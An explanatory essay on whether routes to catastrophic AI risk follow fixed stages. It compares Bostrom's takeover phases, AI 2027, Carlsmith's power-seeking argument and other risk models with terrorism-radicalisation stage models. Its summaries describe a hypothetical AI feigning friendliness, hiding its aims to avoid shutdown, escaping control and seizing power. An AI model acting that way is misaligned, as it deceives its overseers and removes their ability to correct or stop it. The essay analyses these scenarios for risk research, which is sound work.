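# Modelling non-linear pathways to catastrophic AI risk

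## What does it mean for a route to catastrophe to be linear?

Accounts of how artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe usually describe a series of stages. For example, a company builds a system with a dangerous ability, then a criminal misuses it or its operators lose control of it (they can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it), and large-scale harm follows. Writing out such stages is part of risk modelling, which engineers developed for nuclear reactors and spacecraft in the twentieth century and researchers have only recently begun to adapt to advanced AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found no consensus on the state of the art.

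One open question is whether to describe a route to catastrophe as a line of stages. Such a line is easy to follow and fairly easy to quantify, but a real route may fork, run alongside other routes, loop or turn back. The same doubt arose earlier about stage models of how people become terrorists. The question is hard to settle while "linear" has several meanings, because a route can be linear in some senses and not in others.

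### The vocabulary of risk

There is no agreed threshold for catastrophic harm. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) has in mind several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order, and treats existential risks, which threaten humanity's long-term potential, as a subset. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced models, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

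The California definition also requires the harm to arise from a "single incident", so it restricts how the harm happens as well as how large it is. A thousand separate incidents that each killed one person would fall outside the definition, even though the total deaths would be twenty times the threshold. The legislators may have chosen this wording for a practical reason, since a company can report an incident more easily than a trend.

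A hazard is a potential source of harm, an event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, and a consequence is a result of the event. In Chin's example of a cyberattack, the hazard is an AI model that is good at breaking into computer systems, the event is an attack, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure and disrupted supply chains. The hazard is only part of the risk, because how much harm follows also depends on exposure (which people and things the hazard can reach) and vulnerability (how easily they come to harm). PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines both terms for disasters in general. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object that most public attempts to estimate AI risk only measure what models can do.

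Some dangers fit this scheme badly. Chin could not name a single triggering event for carbon emissions from data centres, because the harm builds up continuously. Almost any event might trigger a war that grows out of an AI race between states.

Risk itself combines three things: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. Kaplan and Garrick, whose 1981 definition Touzet and colleagues take up, wrote this as a set of triplets:

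R = {⟨s₁, p₁, x₁⟩, ⟨s₂, p₂, x₂⟩, …, ⟨sₙ, pₙ, xₙ⟩}

Here each s is a scenario, p is its likelihood and x is its consequences. Risk is the whole list of these triples, so even a vivid scenario is only one entry.

A pathway model describes the steps by which a hazard could lead to a harm, usually as a diagram of events or states connected by arrows. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds such models by tracing chains of causes from the features of an AI system to its effects on society. In the strictest kind, a fixed-sequence model, every stage must occur, and the stages must occur in one order.

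*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines a risk scenario in its glossary as a "sequence of causal steps" from hazard to harm. This is a reasonable way to describe a single scenario, because events happen in some sequence even when many other routes were possible. It becomes misleading when someone treats one sequence as a model of all the possible routes. Chin cautions readers that each diagram in the paper shows one scenario, and that others may be just as plausible.

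### Five claims in one word

Suppose a bath overflows and damages the ceiling of the flat below. In the linear version, the tenant puts in the plug, opens the tap and goes out. The water rises, a floating sponge blocks the overflow drain under the rim, and water spills onto the floor and comes through the ceiling. Calling this version linear can mean five separate things, and for each one, a small change to the story would make it false without affecting the other four.

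| Claim | In the linear version | A change that breaks only this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Every stage is necessary | Without the sponge there is no flood | The tap runs faster than a clear drain can empty the bath, so the flood comes with or without the sponge |
| The order is fixed | First the plug, then the tap | The tenant opens the tap, then remembers the plug |
| There is one route | Only a forgotten bath can ruin this ceiling | A pipe under the floor bursts |
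| There is no going back | Once the tap is on, the water only rises | A flatmate comes home, turns off the tap and pulls the plug |
| Effects are proportionate to causes | Each litre on the floor does about as much damage as the last | The plaster soaks up forty litres with no more than a stain, and collapses at the forty-first |

The claims about necessity and about a single route are easy to confuse. If a burst pipe can also ruin the ceiling, then strictly speaking no stage of the bath story is necessary for that harm. So it helps to ask about necessity within a route, meaning whether this sequence can reach its end with a stage missing, and to ask separately whether a sequence of different stages ends in the same harm. Necessity also doesn't imply order. The bath floods only if the plug is in and the tap is running, but either can come first.

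A diagram with boxes in a single row cannot show any of the first four exceptions, even if its author meant only to illustrate one way things might go. Readers then have to guess which of the claims the author would defend.

### Shape and dynamics

The usual picture of a linear accident is a row of dominoes. O'Reilly's *What is Your Accident Model?*, a chapter of *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, uses "domino model" as another name for the view of accidents as a chain of events, each causing the next. A plain row of dominoes is linear in shape and satisfies the first four claims in the table. It breaks the fifth because the flick of a finger can bring down ten thousand dominoes, an effect out of all proportion to the push.

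"Non-linear" therefore has two meanings. One concerns the shape of the route, meaning which states can follow which. On a branching pathway, one state can lead to several next states. Parallel routes are separate sequences that can be under way at once and end in the same harm. On a reversible pathway, a system can return to a less dangerous state.

The other meaning of "linear" concerns dynamics, or how large an effect is and how fast it comes. It derives from mathematics, where a function f is linear if f(ax) = a·f(x) and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Doubling the cause doubles the effect, and the effect of two causes together is the sum of their separate effects. Several mechanisms break this rule. A feedback loop is a chain of effects that returns to its start and strengthens (positive feedback) or weakens (negative feedback) the original change. A threshold is a level below which a cause has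 little effect and above which it has a large one. In a cascade, one failure sets off others. The Systemic Risk Centre (2015) describes how positive feedback in finance can turn a small event into a major crisis while a much larger shock fades away.

Either kind of non-linearity can occur without the other. A driver choosing between three roads faces a branching route, but the petrol used on each may still rise in proportion to the distance driven. Feedback is hard to assign to one kind because the arrow pointing back to an earlier box on a diagram is part of the route's shape, while the growth or damping it produces is part of its dynamics.

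Writers on AI risk often fail to distinguish the two. Chin, who labels each of six AI risks linear or non-linear, speaks of non-linear "pathways" but explains them mainly by feedback loops, cascades, rare extreme outcomes and unforeseen interactions between small failures. That leaves open whether a "linear" risk in this sense could still have several routes. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in the EU, separates more of the properties. It has different entries for risks that materialise quickly, that set off other risks, that are hard or impossible to reverse, and that let a few actors or events cause disproportionate harm. An assessor using the list can therefore mark a risk as irreversible without also calling it cascading.

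### Equifinality and multifinality

In systems theory, equifinality means that different routes lead to the same outcome, and multifinality means that the same starting point leads to different outcomes. A forgotten tap and a burst pipe that ruin the same ceiling are an example of equifinality. Running a bath is an example of multifinality, because it usually ends with someone having a bath but sometimes ends in a flood.

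In *Equifinality and multifinality in developmental psychopathology*, Cicchetti and Rogosch (1996) applied both ideas to how mental disorders develop. They traced equifinality to embryology, where researchers had shown that a normal organism can grow from a whole egg, a divided egg or two fused eggs. This is possible in an open system, which maintains and regulates itself as it changes. In a closed system, changing the starting conditions changes the outcome. Multifinality is possible because the effect of any one component depends on the others around it. Childhood depression, for example, has different implications for development depending on whether it occurs alone or with conduct disorder, a pattern of seriously antisocial behaviour.

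Both patterns already appear in writing on AI. Equifinality appears in AGORA's text of the California law, where three kinds of conduct by a model can lead to the same 50 deaths: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out attacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's or user's control. Multifinality appears in Chin's remark that a model with biological skills can serve medical research as well as weapons development, so the skill alone is weak evidence that harm will follow.

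Engineers have diagrams that show equifinality (the fault tree) and multifinality (the event tree). Jackson and colleagues describe a fault tree as starting from an unwanted outcome and working backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. They describe an event tree as starting from an initiating event and working forwards, splitting wherever a safety system or an operator may succeed or fail.

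Cicchetti and Rogosch argued that some prediction is possible even when pathways vary, because the diversity is limited and some outcomes are much likelier than others. They asked researchers to change how they treat cases that do not fit. Researchers who look for the main cause across a whole group tend to dismiss the remaining variation as error, although some of it may come from individuals who reached the same outcome by a different route. A pathway model that describes the most common route well could miss other routes in the same way.

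### Logical, temporal and expository order

An author can put A before B for different reasons. The order may be logical, meaning that B cannot happen without A. Thieves cannot steal a model that nobody has trained, and in the multi-stage cyberattacks that Jackson and colleagues mention, the later stages succeed only if the earlier ones have. A single case of B without A refutes such a claim.

The order may instead be temporal, meaning only that A usually comes first. For example, most people put the plug in before they open the tap. Exceptions do not refute such a claim, so testing it requires counting cases.

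In an order of exposition, A comes first only because the author had to begin somewhere. The European Commission's chapter sets out risk analysis as five numbered elements, from information-gathering to monitoring after release, and notes that they may overlap and may need repeating. Without that note, a reader could well have taken the list for a step-by-step procedure. Scenarios of AI catastrophe seldom include such a note, so a reader who finds "deception" in chapter two and "takeover" in chapter five may conclude that deception must come before takeover.

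Some stages are necessary by definition, while others are necessary only because a step currently requires rare expertise or expensive equipment. An order that depends on this scarcity would no longer hold if the expertise or equipment became widely available. Chin largely describes AI's role in biological weapons as making certain steps of an existing pathway easier or opening them to more people. A sequence drawn from past attacks by human specialists could therefore describe those attacks accurately but be a poor guide to what an attacker with AI assistance has to do.

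### Where people look and what they guard

The shape of a model matters in practice because it influences which causes people look for. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, a study of eight accident investigation manuals, found that all of them used complex linear models, that the causes investigators identified reflected the model's assumptions, and that those causes then typically became the list of things to fix. According to a bulletin from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), such models are rarely visible or explicitly recognised, and linear ones no longer suit modern process plants. People trying to foresee an AI catastrophe have no actual accident to examine, as these investigators do, so they lack comparable evidence to correct a wrong assumption about the model's shape.

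In AI, the search for warnings mostly starts at the hazard. The European code calls for companies to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and the California law requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. This makes sense if harm has to pass through some measurable ability of a single model. It is less useful in Chin's scenario of gradual loss of control, where AI systems spread through the economy and displace human workers. People want the capabilities in this scenario, so Chin puts most of the safeguards downstream, in how society absorbs the technology and supports those who lose their work.

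Each of the five claims also bears on what a safeguard can achieve. If every stage is necessary and there is only one route, blocking any stage prevents the harm, so it makes sense to choose the stage that is easiest to block. If routes run in parallel, the same block stops only one of them. If the order is not fixed, a later stage may have begun even though an early one has not. If a system can return to an earlier state, preparing for recovery deserves funding alongside prevention. If effects are out of proportion to causes, a run of minor incidents is a poor guide to the size of the next. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system can itself generate failure paths missing from the standard diagrams, a difficulty that reactor engineers did not face. Safeguards at every stage in the diagrams may therefore still leave a route to the harm.

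## Which accounts of AI catastrophe rely on a fixed order of stages?

The best-known accounts of AI catastrophe describe either an AI system taking power from people or a person using an AI system to attack others. Almost all are divided into stages, but few of their authors claim that every stage must occur or that only one order is possible. The order is strictest in accounts of attacks, because some physical steps must come before others. In accounts of takeover, the order often comes from how the author tells the story or sets out the argument.

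### Takeover told as a story

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one of the most influential staged accounts in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, lists four phases:

1. Researchers build a "seed AI", an early system that becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself.
2. The system takes over most of this work and sets off an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in its own abilities.
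3. It prepares in secret, which means making a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly and, if necessary, escaping from human control.
4. It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

Some of this order is logical. A system cannot improve itself before anyone has built it, and secrecy is of little use once it has begun to act openly. But self-improvement and secret preparation could change places. According to the guide, an AI with a few strong skills might use them to develop others. So a system that was already good at strategy could hide its aims first and become superintelligent (far more capable than people in nearly every field) later. The secret phase could also drop out. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of the chapter, the AI may hide its intentions so that its programmers do not shut it down, and a system that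 nobody could shut down would not have this reason to hide.

Bostrom's version has no setbacks, so it reads as a one-way route. Its dynamics are far from linear, however, because an AI that gets better at improving itself creates a positive feedback loop. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the reading group's guide, doubted the link between intelligence and power. He pointed out that brains had grown much more before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. If Davis is right, a system could go through an intelligence explosion and still be unable to take over.

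The blog summary quotes Bostrom as reaching his conclusion "without knowing anything about the detailed means" that a superintelligence would use. His conditions were that it had no intellectual peers and that people had not arranged effective safety measures in advance. Showing that one phase is implausible therefore weakens the story, but not necessarily the argument behind it. But such an argument contains few claims that can be checked. Chin observes that writers who expect a sudden takeover seldom spell out the physical steps, because they regard takeover as the default result of building a superintelligence.

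Later writers moved away from the single storyline. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, described four ways in which AIs could gain a decisive advantage over people, and noted that more than one could happen. For example, an AI could slowly acquire power as people handed over control, then find a way to become far more powerful. In a 2018 essay, *Some conceptual highlights from disjunctive scenarios*, he argued against concentrating on one scenario because people become more likely to miss the alternatives, and because critics can rightly object that the story depends on too many specific details. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, treats AI takeover as one of many "grand challenges", which also include takeover by the people who control a superintelligence, and new destructive technologies.

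*AI 2027*, the most widely read recent scenario, returns to a single timeline for most of its length. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his team at the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. It describes AI developing in short steps, with systems that outperform the best human programmers, then the best AI researchers, and finally people at nearly every mental task. Each kind of system speeds up work on the next. Part of this order holds by definition, because AI research includes programming. A system that can do everything the best researchers do cannot arrive before one that programs as well as they do, although both could arrive at once.

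*AI 2027* then splits into two endings, after evidence emerges that the leading system is working against its developers. In one, the people in charge keep racing a rival country, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down, shut the system off and return to an earlier model that they understand better, and people stay in control. The scenario therefore has a branch and, in the slower ending, a reversal. Both depend on one human decision, and the stages before it follow a single sequence.

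Kokotajlo described the team as "highly uncertain" and hoped that the scenario would "rhyme with reality". In early 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the measurable ones was roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The slower pace is evidence against the scenario's dates but barely tests the order of its stages, since the same milestones could arrive later in the same sequence.

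### Premises arranged in a sequence

The stages in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) are the six premises of an argument. If all six are true, there will be an existential catastrophe by 2070. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand reasonably accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming all the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the estimates.

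| Premise | Estimate, if the premises above are true | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
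| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He warned readers not to rely on the figures. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, partly "depending on my mood".

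In the table, only building, deployment and disempowerment have to happen in a fixed order, and that order is a matter of logic. Incentives and technical difficulties are conditions that can exist for years before anyone builds such a system. The final premise is a judgement about how bad disempowerment would be, so it does not describe a later event.

The arithmetic does not depend on the order either. For any two premises A and B,

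P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B if A is true. An author could begin with the incentives and then ask how likely it is that such systems become feasible if the incentives exist. The two separate numbers would change, but consistent estimates would still give 52 per cent for the pair. Carlsmith also rewrote his argument with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again arrived at about 5 per cent. He had tried to keep his numbers consistent, so the match is no independent confirmation. It does show that the number of stages was a choice about presentation. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises the concern that this way of dividing the risk may bias readers towards low estimates.

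Carlsmith rejected the claim that every stage is necessary. He called his estimates "lower bounds", because AI systems could seize power even if some of the premises were false. For example, someone might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Systems that lack one of the three properties might also seek power. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also worried more generally that the whole picture felt like "a very specific way things could go".

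Carlsmith's premises leave many routes open. A system might gain power by hacking, making money, paying or persuading people, or taking control of automated factories. One system might do this alone, or many might do it while competing. Carlsmith did not assume that AI would advance suddenly or improve itself, so Bostrom's four phases are only one way most of the premises could come true.

The route can also be reversed until near the end. Carlsmith thought it plausible that people would contain a series of increasingly serious failures and respond by recalling products, passing laws or agreeing on international bans. Only permanent disempowerment is an absorbing state, meaning one that is never left. He also saw a very large gap between the last two events in the table, $1 trillion of damage and permanent disempowerment. That damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he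 put the chance of it leading to permanent disempowerment at less than even.

His clearest prediction about timing, which is not among the six premises, was that weaker systems would misbehave first, in situations where people could correct them. He called these failures "warning shots". But a more capable system would be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would detect, so it might show less of it. He allowed that the period of widespread, obvious misbehaviour could be very short or might never occur, so in his account it is only likely that small failures come before large ones.

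### Attacks that people carry out

Accounts of misuse usually begin with intent, move to acquiring the means, and end in an attack. In Chin's biological example, developers release an AI tool for biological design, and a malicious person uses it to help design, produce and release a harmful agent. The person must produce the agent before releasing it, so this part of the order is physically necessary.

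Intent can much more easily come at a different point in the sequence. Chin compares the scenario with the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the perpetrator had expertise and access to highly sophisticated laboratory equipment. Someone whose job provides these can have the means for years before forming any intent to use them. Attackers might also steal a weapon instead of making one, so not every route requires production.

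AI could also make the stages less independent. Chin cites research finding that language models and biological tools could help at several steps of the chain. Previously, an attacker who got past one step might well fail at the next. If the same AI system helps with several steps, they may all become easier at once.

In computer security, the corresponding model is the "kill chain", a military term that analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin applied to computer intrusions in 2011. The chain runs from studying a target, through getting into its network, to doing whatever the attacker came to do. The analysts wanted to help defenders, who can stop an attack by blocking any one stage if the attacker has to complete them all. The assumption that every stage is necessary is often reasonable for an outsider, but an employee who already has access can skip the early stages. The route is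 not one-way either, because an outsider who is blocked can go back and try another way in.

The kill chain also ends too early to model catastrophe, because it stops when the attacker reaches the goal. The attack may follow a fairly fixed sequence, but its effects branch. Chin notes that the harm from a cyberattack depends on its target. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, reportedly led to the loss of 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. An equally skilful attack on a bank or a hospital would have had quite different consequences.

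Researchers still use staged models of this kind. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examined how civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts could contribute to a catastrophe as AI advances. For terrorism, they used a standard formula:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

Suppose AI doubles both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, while severity stays the same. Either change alone would double the expected harm, but together they quadruple it. If the effects added up, as in a linear function, the harm would only triple. A sequence of stages can therefore produce disproportionate effects without any feedback loop. Kempkey and colleagues judged that AI-assisted planning would probably increase both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, although they stressed that such judgements concern the direction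 of a change, not its size.

The analysis uses a longer chain for the escalation of a small war into a war between great powers. It multiplies the rate of small wars by the chance that great powers join on opposing sides, the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that attempts at de-escalation fail. Successful de-escalation ends the chain. A second model covers another route, in which many small wars together may make the world less stable and great-power crises more likely, even if none of them escalates step by step.

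Kempkey and colleagues declined to write a formula for loss of control because they thought the evidence was too speculative and the result would look more precise than it was. They also left out interactions between the pathways. They note that this could understate the total risk if the pathways reinforce one another, or overstate it if the same cause is counted several times.

### Linear risks and branching charts

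Chin's linear and non-linear labels belong to a scheme of seven dimensions. Besides linearity, they are:

- intent, meaning whether anyone means to cause the harm
- competency, meaning whether the AI causes harm by succeeding at something or by failing
- entity, meaning whether humans, AI systems or both are responsible
- polarity, meaning whether one agent or several are involved
- reach, meaning whether the harm extends to outsiders
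- order, which here has nothing to do with sequence and distinguishes direct effects from knock-on effects

Four of the six risks come out as linear and two as non-linear.

| Risk | Label | Chin's example | What Chin emphasises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Linear | An attacker uses an AI design tool to help make and release a biological agent | A direct route from misuse to harm |
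| Cyberattack | Linear | An attacker uses a capable model against targets in several different areas | Misuse of a capable model, possibly with no human involved |
| Sudden loss of control | Linear | A superintelligent AI makes bioweapons and builds drones, and humanity dies out | One AI agent competently carrying out its plans |
| Environmental harm | Linear | Demand for AI leads to more data centres that run on carbon-intensive energy | Harm to people outside the AI industry |
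| Gradual loss of control | Non-linear | AI spreads through the economy and displaces workers, who can no longer afford basic needs | Many agents, and structural weakness in society |
| Geopolitical conflict | Non-linear | An AI race raises tension between states and ends in war | Small triggers that escalate rapidly |

Some of these labels are hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation of non-linearity, which includes feedback loops. Sudden loss of control depends on an AI becoming superintelligent very quickly, perhaps by repeatedly improving itself, which is a feedback loop. Chin still classes the scenario as linear, apparently because a single agent carries out a plan.

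A reader who saw only the flowcharts could easily mistake some linear risks for non-linear ones, and vice versa. As Chin describes them, the charts for the two non-linear risks run straight from one step to the next, for example from an AI race to tension to war. The chart for cyberattacks, a supposedly linear risk, branches into attacks in different areas.

This matters because Chin recommends traditional risk management for linear risks but suggests other methods for non-linear ones. These include Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions between the parts of a system, including the people who run it. An assessor following Chin would therefore use traditional methods for sudden loss of control, although an AI that can anticipate its overseers' responses behaves very differently from a mechanical part such as a valve or a pump.

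Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and that real risks are more interconnected than the table's separate entries suggest. In one of the paper's examples, an AI race leads an authoritarian regime to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. That sequence combines several of the six risks, and no single row describes it.

### The case for stages

Despite these problems, writing out the stages is useful. Chin began partly from the complaint that people discuss human extinction from AI vaguely, with few concrete steps between today's systems and the catastrophe. An author who writes out the steps has to say what happens next, and a critic can then object to one step without rejecting the whole account.

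*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to a closely related set of claims, including that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, and that some capable systems will seek power to achieve their goals. A reader can find the evidence for the first claim convincing and still doubt the second. Readers can also replace any of Carlsmith's estimates they disagree with, as he encouraged them to do. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of his first premise, that the AI systems he describes will become feasible by 2070, and accepts his other estimates gets an overall probability of 7.5 per cent.

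Carlsmith also argued for estimating the risk in stages rather than in one go, because an argument with very few premises can hide how many things must be true for its conclusion to hold. For example, someone who directly estimates the probability that "AI takes over the world" can overlook who would build the system, why they would deploy it and why nobody would manage to stop it.

Stages also show where people could intervene. In Chin's biological example, safeguards can limit what the design tool can do or reduce the likelihood and severity of a pandemic. For sudden loss of control, nearly all the opportunities to intervene come early, because people may be able to do little once a superintelligence exists. Kempkey and colleagues found five factors that recur across their pathways, including the spread of AI capabilities and less time to make decisions. They argue that such shared factors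 deserve priority because changing one would affect several pathways at once.

Some steps are also physical prerequisites, which even a clever system cannot get past by reasoning alone. Carlsmith pointed out that factories for advanced computer chips cost billions of dollars, and that developing new technology can require laboratories, workers and slow experiments. Activity on that scale is hard to hide. These steps deserve more confidence than steps an author added to make a story flow, because they constrain many different stories.

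Two prerequisites can come in either order. For example, an AI system seeking power might need both money and computing capacity, but it could acquire either first.

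## Why did stage models of radicalisation lose support?

Some terrorism researchers have tested stage models against past cases, which researchers studying AI catastrophe don't have. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, American security officials wanted to recognise future attackers before they acted. They used the word "radicalisation" for the changes that lead up to an attack, and several early accounts divided these changes into stages. From about 2010, a number of researchers began to doubt the stages and even the usefulness of the word.

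Simpler explanations of terrorism had already failed. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) points out that by 1981 researchers knew mental illness was no more common among terrorists than among other people of similar background. Poverty also explained little, since many terrorists came from middle-class families. But people with no common profile might still become terrorists by a typical route.

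### Three models

In 2005 the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam compared this route to a staircase that narrows towards the top. That year Quintan Wiktorowicz published a study of al-Muhajiroun, a British activist group whose leader, Omar Bakri Mohammed, preached support for jihad (here, armed struggle in the name of Islam). In 2007 Mitchell Silber and Arvin Bhatt, analysts at the New York Police Department, published a model that drew on eleven plots in six countries. They thought al-Qaeda had inspired but not directed these plots.

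| Model | Stages |
|---|---|
| Moghaddam's staircase | A sense of injustice; a search for options; anger at the people held responsible; a morality that justifies terrorism; joining a terrorist group; seeing enemy civilians as less than human |
| Wiktorowicz's four stages | A crisis or grievance that opens a person to new ideas; contact with the group's activists; acceptance of its leader as the one true authority on Islam; belief that salvation depends on supporting jihad |
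| The police model | Ordinary life; exploring a strict form of Islam, often after a crisis; adopting an ideology that calls for violence, usually in a small group; accepting a personal duty to fight and planning an attack |

On McCauley and Moskalenko's reading, Moghaddam's staircase and Wiktorowicz's four stages are both fixed-sequence models, with no stage left out and only one order.

McCauley and Moskalenko class the police model with Moghaddam's, but it is more loosely defined. Silber and Bhatt never specified which behaviours belonged to each stage or whether those behaviours came in sequence. Klausen (2016), in *A Behavioral Study of the Radicalization Trajectories of American “Homegrown” Al Qaeda-Inspired Terrorist Offenders*, adds that Silber and Bhatt applied the stages only to groups of plotters, not to individuals.

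Different summaries of the same model can also divide it into different stages. *Empirical Assessment of Domestic Radicalization* (Jensen and LaFree, 2016) lists four stages for Wiktorowicz's model: a crisis that opens a person to new ideas, a search for religious answers, a change of outlook that brings the person into line with the group, and indoctrination. The summary in the table instead has a separate stage for meeting the activists and none for the religious search.

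The police model omits several points at which a person could take a different path. In the model, a person in crisis explores Salafi Islam, a strict form of the religion, and then adopts a version that justifies violence. McCauley and Moskalenko ask why someone in crisis would turn to religion rather than to socialism or nationalism. They also ask why someone drawn to Salafi Islam would choose the violent version, when the more common one treats politics as a distraction and forbids killing civilians. Many people presumably take a different path at each of these points, but Silber and Bhatt would not have seen them because they studied only plots.

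### Support for the steps but not for the transitions

*Terrorisme* (Lygre, 2009), a Norwegian psychology thesis, checked Moghaddam's staircase against published research. This was not a hostile test, because Lygre had earlier co-written a review that judged the staircase a promising way to organise the field. For each step, Lygre looked for evidence supporting the psychological theories behind it, evidence connecting those theories with terrorism, and evidence of the transition to the next step.

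The theories concern processes such as relative deprivation (the sense of having less than one deserves), aggression against the wrong target, and obedience. Most of the theories had empirical support, but Lygre found none for the transitions between stages, and little evidence linking these processes directly to terrorism.

This is a serious gap, because a stage model is largely a claim about transitions. Psychologists can show that unfair treatment makes people angry, and separately that people obey authority, without learning whether angry people go on to join organisations that demand obedience. The same findings would fit a staircase with its floors in another order, or a set of influences with no order. Lygre's result means that evidence for the separate theories can't be counted as evidence for the staircase. It doesn't show that the transitions never happen, since they may simply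 not have been studied.

### Belief without action, and action without belief

Critics objected most to how these models handle the move from approving of violence to taking part in it. Moghaddam's staircase presents this move as one floor among several. Silber and Bhatt treated the decision to act as a natural extension of the ideology. John Horgan, a psychologist who studies terrorism, saw a practical reason for merging belief and action. Attacks are very hard to predict, while people with radical beliefs are much more numerous and easier to find, so officials began to look for the beliefs instead. Randy Borum argued in 2011 that researchers should separate how people develop extremist beliefs from how they become involved in violence.

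Research on other kinds of behaviour also suggests a wide gap between thought and action. McCauley and Moskalenko cite findings that about 45 per cent of college students report suicidal thoughts, while 5 per cent attempt suicide at some point. They say the gap is even wider for political violence, with 99 per cent of people who hold radical ideas never acting on them.

McCauley and Moskalenko do not show the calculation, but their other figures suggest where it comes from. In polls, at least 5 per cent of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. They project this to about 50,000 adults in each country and put the number of people who have acted at perhaps hundreds. If that number were 500, it would be 1 per cent of 50,000. This figure is rough, because people do not commit themselves to anything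 by answering a poll and some of those who acted may not have held the beliefs.

The 99 per cent figure is consistent with Moghaddam's staircase, which narrows towards the top because he expected most people to stay on the lower floors. But it does show that radical belief is not enough to produce violence. It also makes belief a poor warning sign, since the police would have to watch about a hundred people who approve of violence for every one who commits it.

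Cases in which people act before they believe are stronger evidence against the staircase, because they should not occur if the sequence is fixed. Marc Sageman studied 172 participants in jihad against the West and found that family and friendship were central to how they became involved. According to McCauley and Moskalenko, he gives examples of people who developed a radical ideology only after relatives or friends had brought them into a militant group. Horgan pointed to research on "accidental" guerrillas, people drawn into fighting by campaigns against insurgents and terrorists.

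McCauley and Moskalenko list love, the pursuit of status and the slippery slope among the things that can lead to radical action without radical ideas. Horgan described involvement as usually gradual, from legal activism to small jobs such as carrying messages or scouting a location, and only then to shooting and planting bombs. Someone might carry the first message as a favour to a brother and take up the group's beliefs much later, if at all.

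Horgan still thought that violent beliefs often come before violent action, which would make this order common but not necessary. This matters for policy because a government that thinks the order is necessary can hope to prevent attacks by suppressing ideas. Critics called this a "conveyor belt" theory, in which ideology carries people mechanically towards violence. They warned that targeting ideas would provoke a backlash among the many people who held them but would never have acted on them.

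### A puzzle and two pyramids

Mohammed Hafez and Creighton Mullins argued in 2015 that case histories do not show an orderly progression. They compared radicalisation to a puzzle with four pieces: grievances, networks of friends and relatives, an ideology that justifies violence, and an enabling environment such as internet contacts or training camps. All four must be present, but they need not appear in a set order.

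The puzzle therefore drops the fixed order but still treats every element as necessary, which has its own problems. McCauley and Moskalenko object that models of this kind explain little about lone attackers, who have no connection with a militant group or its camps. Klausen accepted the criticism of a single orderly sequence but found the puzzle "hardly more precise". If the four pieces can come together in any way, finding them all in a biography is weak evidence for the model.

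McCauley and Moskalenko proposed two separate pyramids, one for opinion and one for action. The numbers of people shrink towards the top of each.

| Level | Opinion pyramid | Action pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feel a personal moral duty to take up violence | Take illegal action that targets civilians |
| Upper middle | Think that the cause justifies violence | Take illegal action for the cause |
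| Lower middle | Believe in the cause but do not justify violence | Take legal political action for the cause |
| Base | Do not care about the cause | Do nothing for the cause |

People can skip levels, and they can move down as well as up. They can also be high in the opinion pyramid and low in the action pyramid, or the reverse, and the two pyramids together allow 16 combinations. Humam al-Balawi, for example, spent months calling for jihad online but did nothing more until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then carried out a suicide bombing at a CIA base in Afghanistan. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motive why so few people with radical opinions act on them.

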